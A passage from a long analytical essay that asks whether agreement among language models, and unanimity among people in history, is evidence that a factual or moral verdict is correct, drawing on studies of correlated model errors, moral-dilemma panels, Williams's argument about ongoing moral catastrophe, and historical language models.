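Models rarely seem to have such a minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the rule on 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions filtered to keep only those that leading models of the time got wrong. The rule chose the wrong answer 80% of the time. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on these questions, but the results for individual models show none. Applied to each model's own repeated answers, the rule was right between 8% and 29% of the time, about as often as the models' single answers. On 100 easier factual questions, it did between one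 point worse and six points better than a model's average answer, with margins of error of about eight points. On questions about future events, no rule beat chance.

Even with an ideal group of voters, the surprisingly popular rule could not correct a unanimous mistake, because an answer that gets 100% of the votes can't be less popular than anyone predicted. The rule can correct a mistake only if at least one voter knows better and votes accordingly.

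Averaging forecasts has similar limits. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between the errors of pairs of models was 0.77, so by the formula for the effective number of judges, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro reports 1.3).

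This correlation overstates how much bias the models share. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because they miss each outcome by the same amount. Unpredictable events therefore make errors correlate even among forecasters with no common flaw. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Some of their errors were avoidable, since the combined forecast of the site's users had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model. However, the users could follow the news while each question was open.

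### One model agreeing with itself

Many systems ask a single model the same question repeatedly and treat consistent answers as a sign that the model is right. Ding tested this signal mainly on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and two smaller versions of it. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers by putting each question to a model 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

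Ding measured what share of the 50 answers agreed with each other and compared this with whether the most common answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement was a sign of correctness in every combination, but often only a weak one.

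Agreement was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On 77% of its results for the science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the science results, so the error rate was only four points lower when agreement was high. GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% when agreement was high.

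Part of GPT-4.1's consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal this problem, because the order influences every answer.

These error rates come from an old model that mostly answered without step-by-step reasoning, and they don't show how reliable agreement between different models is. Ding also ran a small comparison between companies, giving three Claude models 46 of the science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered. All four models were wrong on six. But Ding warns that some answers in the key may be wrong, and on one of the six, every model chose D where the answer key listed B.

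### Why models make the same mistakes

The most common explanation for the errors shared by models from different companies is that the models learn from much of the same text. The four models Fukui tested wrongly attributed or denied the same features. Across the ten features, the correlations between any two models' biases ranged from about 0.86 to 0.98, while the models differed more in which scripts they knew well. Fukui concludes that the text they all learned from caused the shared errors. Spiro reaches a similar conclusion from the subjects on which models overestimated the chance of an event. The pattern closely resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87), as if the models had inherited it from human writing. But this comparison covers only five subject areas, and neither study can separate the effect of text from that of other things the models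 have in common.

Shared facts and misconceptions can't fully explain the agreement, because models also agreed in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment with random characters. The researchers measured agreement over 10,000 strings with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for how often each model gives each answer, so a shared tendency to choose B would not explain it. The models must have responded in similar ways to particular strings. The pattern was much the same when the researchers made the models' answers more random.

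Similar tuning may also lead models to make the same mistakes. After initial training on text, developers train models further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models tuned this way. Spiro suggests that developers' similar ideas of a helpful answer may make their models more alike, but did not test this.

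Developers also train models on text that other models have written, which can pass on mistakes. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a possible reason for the similar answers it reports, but adds that the causes are unclear because companies do not disclose how they train their models. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models with entirely separate origins are unlikely to match so closely, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between these two. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, would not exclude such connections.

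Models sometimes make the same mistake because of how a question is written. Test writers try to make the wrong options in multiple-choice questions look right, and a good wrong option will attract many models (and people). But models also give the same wrong answer when they have no options to choose from. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that, on a mathematics benchmark, models gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the problems that several of them got wrong. Random matches would be very rare there, but a natural slip in the working can lead every solver to the same result.

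No study has yet measured how much each cause contributes. To do so, researchers would need equally capable models that differ in only one respect, such as their training text. Goel and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

### How much agreement should one expect?

Whether a match rate of 60% is high depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues' baseline of 33% assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. In the comparison with Claude models, Ding used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to choose certain letters when it is wrong.

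| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected | What the expected rate allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs among 71 models (Helm) | 60% | 33% | Random choice |
| Pairs among 349 models (Hugging Face) | 42% | 13% | Random choice |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15 questions) | 31% | Preferences for certain letters |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% | Preferences for certain letters |
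| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% | Preferences for certain letters |

The excess survives in Ding's comparison, but the samples are tiny, and the difference for Opus could be due to chance.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also account for models choosing some wrong options more often than others. They gave 38 recent models ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is the expected level of shared wrong answers and 1 is the maximum, typical pairs still scored around 0.1 to 0.2. Questions that are hard for every model add to this excess, because the expected level assumes that the two models' errors fall on questions independently.

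Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to identify the pairs of models most likely to fail together. They measured how similar two models' answers to open-ended prompts were by compressing the answers together, since texts with patterns in common take up less space that way. The most similar fifth of pairs scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers, and the least similar fifth scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore reduce shared errors, but even the least similar pairs had more of them than expected.

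The dispute about baselines is sharper for questions with no single right answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which mostly responded to different prompts. In the best-known example, most of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river.

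In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to different prompts are bound to differ because they are about different things. They compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times that share. But that experiment compared repeated answers from the same model, so the excess is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with each other.

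Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from 15 models and found that 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They claim only that the published evidence fails to show a hivemind, not that models are diverse. Jiang and colleagues concede part of the point in the current text of their paper, where they describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline.

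The baseline matters for explaining why models agree and for deciding whether a panel of people would do better. It matters less for deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer. If a question misleads every model, their answer is wrong even if the question would have misled every person too.

### Moral questions have no answer key

When models on a moral panel choose between "permissible" and "impermissible", two wrong verdicts on the same case always match, so the match rates of 60% and 87% don't apply. The relevant measure for these panels is how often the models are wrong on the same cases.

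At least 7% of unanimous answers were wrong in Fukui's study and 9% in Kohli's, compared with at most 5% in the study on Colombian law. These rates cannot be applied directly to moral verdicts because they depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose and how many weak models they included. A set of moral cases about torture for amusement would probably produce almost no unanimous errors, while a set about practices that people have only begun to question might produce many.

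The likely causes of shared factual errors also apply to moral questions. Models learn their moral views from overlapping text, and developers deliberately tune how they answer moral questions. Since models' errors coincide in law, mathematics and science, their moral errors are unlikely to be independent. But the factual studies can't show which moral questions the models get wrong, or how strongly those errors are correlated.

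These results also don't show that more capable models share more of their moral mistakes. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues could tell shared mistakes from shared right answers because the answers could be checked. Greater agreement among newer models on moral questions might reflect either.

An answer key written by experts for moral questions would be open to the same doubts as Fukui's answers about religion or the Colombian question about when the law begins to protect life. A key for the dementia case would record the experts' views on lying to patients, and if they shared the models' blind spot, the panel's mistaken verdict would count as correct.

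## How closely do models agree on moral questions, compared with people?

Moral questions have no answer key, but researchers can measure how often models agree on them and whether people agree as often. Only a few studies count unanimous verdicts. Most comparisons with people look at the agreement between pairs of judges, the reasons each side gives, or the spread of opinion.

### How often panels are unanimous

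Five models were unanimous on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios. They all agreed on 10 of the 15 trolley problems and similar cases, in which someone can usually save several people by sacrificing one. They also agreed on 17 of the 25 cases about themes such as care, loyalty and sanctity, and on 9 of the 10 contemporary policy dilemmas. The remaining 43 unanimous verdicts were on the other 50 scenarios, which are variants of 20 basic cases, so the 79 verdicts cover fewer than 79 separate questions.

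All five models allowed pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one, and labeled their reasoning utilitarian. Only Gemini allowed pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save the five. The models also disagreed about flag desecration, the sale of body parts, inheritance tax and consensual cannibalism.

On the 21 disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, which implies that about 15 of the scenarios had a single dissenter. Each of the five models was the lone dissenter at least once. Leaving one model off the panel would therefore have made about three more scenarios unanimous on average, and a user of the smaller panel would not have known that those scenarios were disputed.

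Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 over all 100 scenarios but only 0.08 on the 21 disputed ones, which is close to chance. A low figure is expected there because Madur selected those scenarios for the models' disagreement. Even if all 21 had been 4–1 splits, alpha could not have been much above 0.2.

Madur says people also tend to disagree on the disputed scenarios, and gives heritable gene editing, autonomous weapons and predictive policing as examples. But the published list of the 21 disputed scenarios includes only one contemporary dilemma, about AI safety and the race for more capable AI. According to that list, the five models agreed on all three of Madur's examples.

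Madur wrote the scenarios alone, and no panel of ethicists validated them or any answers to them. Many are textbook cases that almost certainly appeared in the models' training data. Madur warns that the models may have memorized the standard answers, in which case their agreement would partly come from training on the same texts.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues later found less unanimity in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026). They gave five models 60 short medical dilemmas and analyzed the 59 that all five answered. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time, compared with about 90% in Madur's study. The counts of agreeing pairs imply that between 28 and 38 of the 59 verdicts were unanimous. Seven of these endorsed the proposed action, and the rest rejected it. One reason for the lower agreement may be Llama-3-8B, a small, older model that endorsed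 the action in 17% of its answers, while the others did so in 39% to 44%. Its dissents would lower agreement whether or not they were correct.

*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues, tested five models on 1,000 dilemmas modeled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When the models voted separately, they were unanimous on 364 dilemmas (36%), compared with about 6% if each had chosen at random. After up to five rounds of discussion, they were unanimous on 947. After the discussion, the models were also further from human preferences. The average gap between models and people in how strongly features such as age or the number of lives affected their choices grew from 0.21 to 0.32.

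### Do models also give the same reasons?

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed with each other about as often as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each labeled the same 500 short items, and three people from a pool of five also labeled each item. Pairs of models gave the same label 91% of the time, and pairs of people did so 88% of the time.

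They differed much more in their reasons. When annotators or models judged an everyday action wrong, they explained why by choosing one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The researchers compared these choices using Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number at least one chose. Scores range from 0 for no shared principles to 1 for identical choices. Suppose one model objects to the carer's lie because it is untruthful and disrespectful, and another because it is untruthful and harmful. They share one principle out of three, so their overlap is 0.33.

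| What the researchers compared | Between the three models | Between people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles cited, commonsense items (overlap) | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Principles cited, items about duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Main objection to an excuse (share matching) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Reason for a verdict about fairness (share matching) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

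The last column also includes four smaller open models. On the commonsense items, harm and respect made up about 60% of the principles cited by both people and the three models. The models' higher overlap therefore doesn't simply reflect heavier use of these two principles. The models seem to have cited the same principles for the same items, although the number of principles each judge chose could also affect the score.

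In one item, a driver refuses to pay cash at a toll booth with the excuse "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but not all for the same reason. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models responded to the theft and classified the excuse as morally wrong.

Agreement is weaker evidence of separate judgment when everyone gives the same reason. Suppose five people accept the lie to the dementia patient for different reasons, and only one of them does so because the truth would cause fresh grief. If the truth turns out not to distress this patient, only that person's verdict loses its support. If five models all gave that reason, all five verdicts would lose their support, so counting them as five separate judgments would overstate the case for the lie.

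Good judges may cite the same principle because it is the right one, so overlap in the models' reasons doesn't show that those reasons are mistaken. Machidon and colleagues also stress that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict. The human comparison is narrow because the five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds, and a more varied group would probably have agreed less.

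The studies also found that models tend to neglect some considerations. On the items about duties and excuses, people cited promise-keeping more often than any other principle, at 27% of mentions, and the models cited it far less. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the points that people and models raised about 500 dilemmas. For every model tested, consequences, harm or benefit made up a larger share of the points that only people raised than of those that only the model raised. If all the models on a panel give a consideration too little weight, they will not disagree about it.

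### Does a panel reflect the range of human opinion?

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares models with a much larger group of people. Its 1,618 dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where users describe a real conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Comments supplied about 32 human judgments per dilemma, and the researchers collected about as many from each of ten models. They sorted the commenters' and models' reasons into 60 values.

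The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 82% of all their mentions, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models favored mostly the same values as people but relied on them much more heavily. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The difference was smaller within each dilemma, where people scored 0.57 and models 0.46 on a measure of how varied the values were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

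The researchers also tested whether the verdicts of a panel of models would divide as people's do. They drew each judgment from a randomly chosen model and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among people. The shares differed by 22 percentage points on average. The panel came closer to people than any single model, but the best single models were only one to three points behind.

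The gap widened to about 30 points on the dilemmas that divided people most. If half the commenters found an action acceptable, typically roughly 80% or 20% of the panel's judgments would be "acceptable". The panel agreed much more than people did on these dilemmas, though it was not unanimous on all of them, which would have produced a gap of about 50 points. Individual models often gave the same answer almost every time, usually "acceptable".

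Some of the gap may come from the method. The commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that another model had rewritten to make them harder to recognize. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers gave a model a mix of values to consider, drawn from people's comments, the gap on the most divisive dilemmas fell from 31 points to 5, so the models could produce more varied verdicts than they did by default. However, verdicts adjusted to match people's opinions would not provide an independent check on those opinions.

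### Uniform answers to difficult choices

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), of Harvard's Allen Lab, tested "tragic trade-offs", in which a person must sacrifice one deeply held value for another. In one, a chief executive can afford to improve either a factory's safety or its pollution controls. They ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B 15 times each. The models rated tragic trade-offs (4.7) about as difficult as choices between two everyday values (4.9) and much more difficult than choices between a deeply held value and something like profit (2.3). Yet in 52 of the 60 trials the models chose the first option, which was worker safety in one tragic trade-off and flood prevention in the other. They chose the second option twice and the midpoint of the scale six times. In earlier research, people divided roughly evenly on such choices.

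Hubbard and colleagues compare the models' claims of difficulty to crocodile tears, because the models appear to agonize and then favor the same values almost every time. The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, a press release about the study, says that all four models converged in nearly 87% of the trials. But each trial tested only one model, so the figure is a share of individual answers and does not measure how often all four models agreed.

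The result is also based on only two tragic trade-offs, and in both the models favored the option listed first. When the models took a side in choices between everyday values, they picked the first option 26 times and the second three times. Some of the uniformity may therefore come from the order of the options.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the order and tested 25 physicians and 12 models on the same 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. A language model drafted the dilemmas, and physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. On 24 of the final 50, neither option won the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Each model answered every case ten times, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer every time on at least half of the cases. A model's answers varied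 no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others (the average correlation was −0.005), so asking one model repeatedly would not reveal that doctors disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a similar contrast in Moral Machine dilemmas, where models express almost fixed preferences and people's are more graded.

Consistent models do not always agree with each other. Chandak and colleagues found that the 12 models differed considerably in how they ranked values such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm. In one dilemma, both the models and the physicians were divided over whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) also reports that models rely on different moral concerns from one another and from people, and that the differences grow as models become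 more capable. These findings are evidence against all models sharing one moral outlook, although models with different priorities can still reach the same verdict on most cases.

### Unanimous models and divided people

Unanimity among models on a case that divides informed people is a useful sign of a common cause. If 70% of physicians favor one option, five physicians chosen at random will all agree about 17% of the time. If opinion is evenly split, that falls to about 6%. Over the 24 clinical dilemmas that split the physicians, groups of five would therefore be unanimous on about four at most, on average. If five models were unanimous on 15 of them, something would probably be influencing the models that does not influence the physicians in the same way.

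To use this sign, a researcher needs judgments from both people and models on the same cases. The people should know the relevant facts and have considered both options, because people can also disagree when some of them have misread the case. Physicians judging clinical dilemmas meet this condition better than Reddit commenters judging strangers' family quarrels. Madur's scenarios on gene editing, autonomous weapons and predictive policing would suit such a comparison, but the study did not collect human judgments.

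When models agree on a question that divides people, the models may still be right. Some physicians might choose the other option because they fear a lawsuit or learned an outdated practice, and the models might agree because they have identified the better one. The yes-or-no format can also exaggerate the difference between models and people by turning five weak preferences into a unanimous verdict. A reviewer who finds such a case still has to examine the reasons on both sides.

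Models can also all give one verdict when people all give the opposite one. In one of Machidon and colleagues' items, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for selling the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all disagreed. A reviewer could not tell from the votes alone which side was right, but would know to examine the item.

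Comparing the verdicts of people and models would not reveal a mistake that both make. Because models learn from human writing, they are especially likely to inherit the errors that almost everyone makes. For example, carers, ethicists and models could all approve the lie because they all overlooked the dementia patient's earlier request never to be deceived.

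## What do the widely shared moral errors of the past show about agreement?

People in earlier societies widely accepted practices that almost everyone now condemns. Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years, and English law once treated a wife as part of her husband's legal person. If earlier societies could agree on moral views that were seriously wrong, people today may be doing the same, and models trained on their writing may repeat those errors.

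### Williams's two arguments

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that liberal Western societies are probably committing a terrible wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as a serious wrong that happens on a large scale and involves many members of society. A single wrongful execution does not meet this definition, but slavery does, partly because responsibility extended to people who bought what enslaved workers produced.

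Williams argues by induction that people today probably have major moral blind spots, as past societies did. Nearly every past society practiced oppressive discrimination, fought unnecessary wars or approved of torture. Many of those responsible seem to have believed they were acting well, although Williams, who is not a historian, calls this largely a personal impression. The Romans owned slaves and crucified people, yet they thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice. They knew how much progress they had made but not how much remained, and people today are in the same position.

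The disjunctive argument relies on there being many ways to go wrong. A society can be mistaken about which beings matter, what harms them, how to punish crime, whom to help or what it owes to future generations. It can often err in either direction, for example by punishing too harshly or too leniently. Some errors may concern questions that nobody has raised.

Small doubts about individual practices can add up to a large chance of being wrong about at least one. Suppose someone is 90%, 95% and 98% confident that three practices are not catastrophically wrong. If the three judgments are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%, which leaves a 16% chance that at least one practice is catastrophically wrong. Williams's example has 15 practices and 95% confidence in each. Under the same assumption, the chance that all 15 judgments are right is 0.95¹⁵, or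 about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one practice is catastrophically wrong.

The answer changes if the judgments are not independent.

| How the 15 possible errors are related | Chance of at least one | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause produces all of them or none | 5% | 0.75 |
| They are independent | 54% | 0.75 |
| No two can occur together | 75% | 0.75 |

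Williams considers the 54% figure conservative, partly because many of the possible errors exclude one another. If errors instead had a common cause, a society would be less likely to have any, but a society that had one would probably have many.

The result also depends heavily on the 5% chance of error for each practice. People find it hard to tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance, and if the true figure is 0.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 7%. The inductive argument provides a check on such figures. If nearly every past society committed a catastrophe, 7% looks too low for the present one, unless something important has changed.

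Williams doubts that people can protect themselves from moral error by hedging, as someone might avoid meat in case animals matter morally. Hedging requires many sacrifices when there are many possible errors, fails when the opposite choice might also be wrong, and cannot guard against an error that nobody has thought of. Williams instead recommends faster intellectual progress, both in ethics and in the sciences on which moral judgments depend. The results must also reach the people who can act on them. For example, if philosophers learn that conscious beings deserve protection and scientists learn that dolphins are conscious, fishing practices must still change before dolphins benefit.

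Societies should also stay flexible enough to correct an error once they find it, which means saving resources and avoiding laws that later generations cannot undo. Williams gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but too few states ratified. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. Williams thinks faster progress could justify large sacrifices, even of some privacy, but accepts that these measures might themselves be wrong.

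### What the arguments leave open

Every society could be guilty of a catastrophe even if nearly all its shared moral judgments were right. Suppose a society agrees on 200 moral judgments, each with an independent 2% chance of being seriously wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, even though each judgment is 98% likely to be right. Williams's conclusion is about a whole society, but someone using a panel of models wants to know whether one verdict is right. Past moral catastrophes show that unanimous judgments can be seriously wrong, but they don't show what share of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

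We cannot estimate the share of widely held moral judgments that were wrong by counting famous errors. Writers choose slavery and religious persecution as examples because they were terrible, and seldom mention the equally wide agreement that parents should feed their children. This makes agreement look less reliable than it was. But any list of past errors omits those that people still make, because nobody recognizes them as errors yet, and this biases the estimate in the other direction. We do not know which omission has the larger effect.

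Williams doubts that moral progress has already corrected the worst errors, because a generation free of moral error would probably come just after one that had made very few, and Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. This is a good argument against the view that no moral catastrophes remain, but it does not show that a society in which most adults can read, vote and publish has as many catastrophes as Rome did.

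Williams also assumes that there are moral facts, and accepts that people who deny this can escape the argument. But verdicts can be wrong by the standards of the people who give them. American slaveholders who declared in 1776 that all men are created equal could be accused of inconsistency whether or not there are moral facts. Other philosophers hold that people do no wrong if they could not have known better. Whether slaveholders could have known better is partly a historical question.

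### Who agreed?

On December 20, 1860, a convention in South Carolina voted 169 to 0 to leave the United States. Its declaration of causes, adopted four days later, was largely a defense of slavery. The delegates knew others disagreed, since they complained that the northern states had denounced slavery as sinful.

The convention was unanimous partly because of who was allowed to take part. Every pair of delegates agreed, but that year's census counted 703,708 inhabitants in the state, of whom 402,406 (57%) were enslaved and could not vote. If every free inhabitant had approved of slavery and nine in ten enslaved people had opposed it, approval would have been about 49%, and two inhabitants chosen at random would have agreed only about half the time.

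Enslaved people had been stating their objections for generations. In 1777 Prince Hall and other Black residents of Massachusetts petitioned the legislature to end slavery there, arguing that they had the same natural right to freedom as everyone else. Ten years later in London, Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved in Grenada, published a book that answered the usual defenses of slavery, including those based on the Bible.

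Wives' legal subjection followed a similar pattern. William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) explained that marriage suspended a woman's separate legal existence, and presented most of the resulting restrictions as for her benefit. Her husband controlled her earnings and much of her property. In 1776 Abigail Adams asked her husband John, a member of the Continental Congress, to limit husbands' power in America's new laws. He replied, "I cannot but laugh." In 1856 thousands of British women petitioned for wives' right to their own property and earnings. No woman could vote for the Parliament that received the petition, and wives did not gain full property rights in England until 1882.

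Some members of the wronged groups shared these errors, so exclusion does not explain all of the agreement. Some formerly enslaved Romans went on to own slaves, so a person could object to being enslaved without objecting to slavery. In 1889 more than a hundred British women signed a public appeal against giving women the vote. John Stuart Mill had argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that women's acceptance of their position was weak evidence, because men had brought them up to accept it.

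Other victims could not object at all. Greek and Roman parents sometimes left unwanted newborns outdoors to die, and Aristotle recommended a law against raising deformed children. Some of the dissent came from outsiders. The Roman historian Tacitus wrote that the Jews thought it a crime to kill an unwanted child, and he listed this among their peculiar customs.

### Could people have noticed?

Elizabeth Anderson's *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), a lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, explains that the powerful are poor judges of their own conduct because they tend to mistake what suits them for what is right, and the people they dominate have little means of correcting them. Anderson uses this to identify moral progress without assuming that present views are better. A change in moral opinion is more likely to be an improvement if it results from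 correcting a known bias, for example by making slaveholders answer to the enslaved. This also partly answers the worry that Williams judges the past by today's standards.

In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance*, Michele Moody-Adams (1994) rejects the idea that a culture can make its members unable to see that a practice is wrong. Some philosophers had said this of slaveholders in ancient Greece. Moody-Adams thinks much apparent moral blindness is affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. Aristotle defended slavery but reported that others thought it unjust because it rested on force. A slaveholder who heard that view but ignored it was not simply unable to know better.

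Williams puts more weight on sincerity and suspects that many wrongdoers truly believed in what they did. Both may be right, since a person can sincerely hold a belief that survived only because they avoided questions that threatened it. But the difference matters for finding errors, because avoiding questions leaves traces, while blindness with no outward signs would be undetectable from within a society.

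Slavery and the subjection of wives had three marks that people could have noticed without first deciding whether the practice was wrong:

- **The judges benefited.** Most delegates to the South Carolina convention owned slaves, and the men who wrote and applied marriage law gained control of their wives' property.
- **The people who bore the cost had no vote.** When they objected anyway, nobody with power had to respond.
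- **Defenders evaded objections instead of answering them.** John Adams laughed. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them, which would have been unnecessary if its members had had a convincing answer.

These marks are reasons to examine a verdict, not proof that it is wrong. Imprisoning violent offenders may be justified even though most people benefit from it, many prisoners cannot vote, and the public rarely hears their objections. The marks are evidence of error only if they are more common among wrong verdicts than right ones. They were drawn from cases already known to be errors, so those cases do not show how large that difference is. The marks would also have been less useful for judging the practice of leaving infants to die, because infants could not object.

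In the dementia case, staff benefit from the lie because a calm patient is easier to look after, and the patient has no say at that moment. Casey and colleagues did ask people with memory problems, who accepted white lies in some circumstances, so the affected group has not been entirely excluded. It would be more worrying if someone objected that this patient had asked, while still well, never to be deceived, and nobody could answer.

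### What models trained on old text say

Modern models are trained on text about abolition and women's suffrage, so their verdicts cannot show what verdicts a panel of models would have given before those reforms. Researchers can partly test this with historical language models, which are trained only on text written before a given date.

The largest such model to date is Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. They trained it on English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* lists books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law among the sources. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the cutoff. Talkie also learned from much older writing, so its answers do not represent the opinion of any one year.

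*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's moral verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Each model supplied a verdict and then a reason. The researchers sampled each item 25 times and chose one representative answer, giving priority to the model's more common position.

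The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 items. Talkie's chosen answers called spanking and the death penalty for murder "justifiable", and called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". Other items covered contraception, same-sex relations, women in high political office and married women taking paid work when their husbands could support them.

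The figure of 10 out of 12 overstates how much moral opinion has changed in general. The researchers chose contested topics and drew a third of the items from a list ranked by how far public opinion had moved. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take sides, because in 94 of 300 initial trials it commented on the question instead of answering it. Talkie's answers were divided on spanking and euthanasia.

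Yakura and colleagues warn that a historical model's answers do not establish what people of the period believed. Educated and well-connected people wrote more of the surviving text, and libraries preserved some texts better than others. Early opinion polls offer limited support for reading the answers as public opinion. Eight items had a poll from before 1970, and Talkie's verdict matched the direction of the oldest poll on five of them, while a coin toss would match four on average. The polls were also taken after Talkie's cutoff, so they are an imperfect test.

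People may still treat Talkie's answers as evidence about the past. In an experiment, Yakura and colleagues asked 240 participants how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating on a seven-point scale fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who interacted with Talkie, compared with 5.54 to 5.39 among those who interacted with GPT-5.5. One participant wondered, much as Williams does, which of today's beliefs future generations will find shocking.

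Other historical models provide less evidence about moral verdicts. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. They tested its knowledge, language skills and sense of word meanings, but report no moral verdicts. They say it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", and 97.7% of its training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections.

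Their work also shows that later ideas are hard to keep out. An early version of TypewriterLM correctly explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation. The likely source was a journal of the US House of Representatives that the library had dated to 1789, the year of its first volume. Luo and colleagues can detect such leaks by asking the model about events, but they warn that later social values may have leaked in unnoticed. Talkie has a similar problem. Its makers, talkie-lm, used a language model as a judge when tuning it for conversation, which could have introduced modern preferences.

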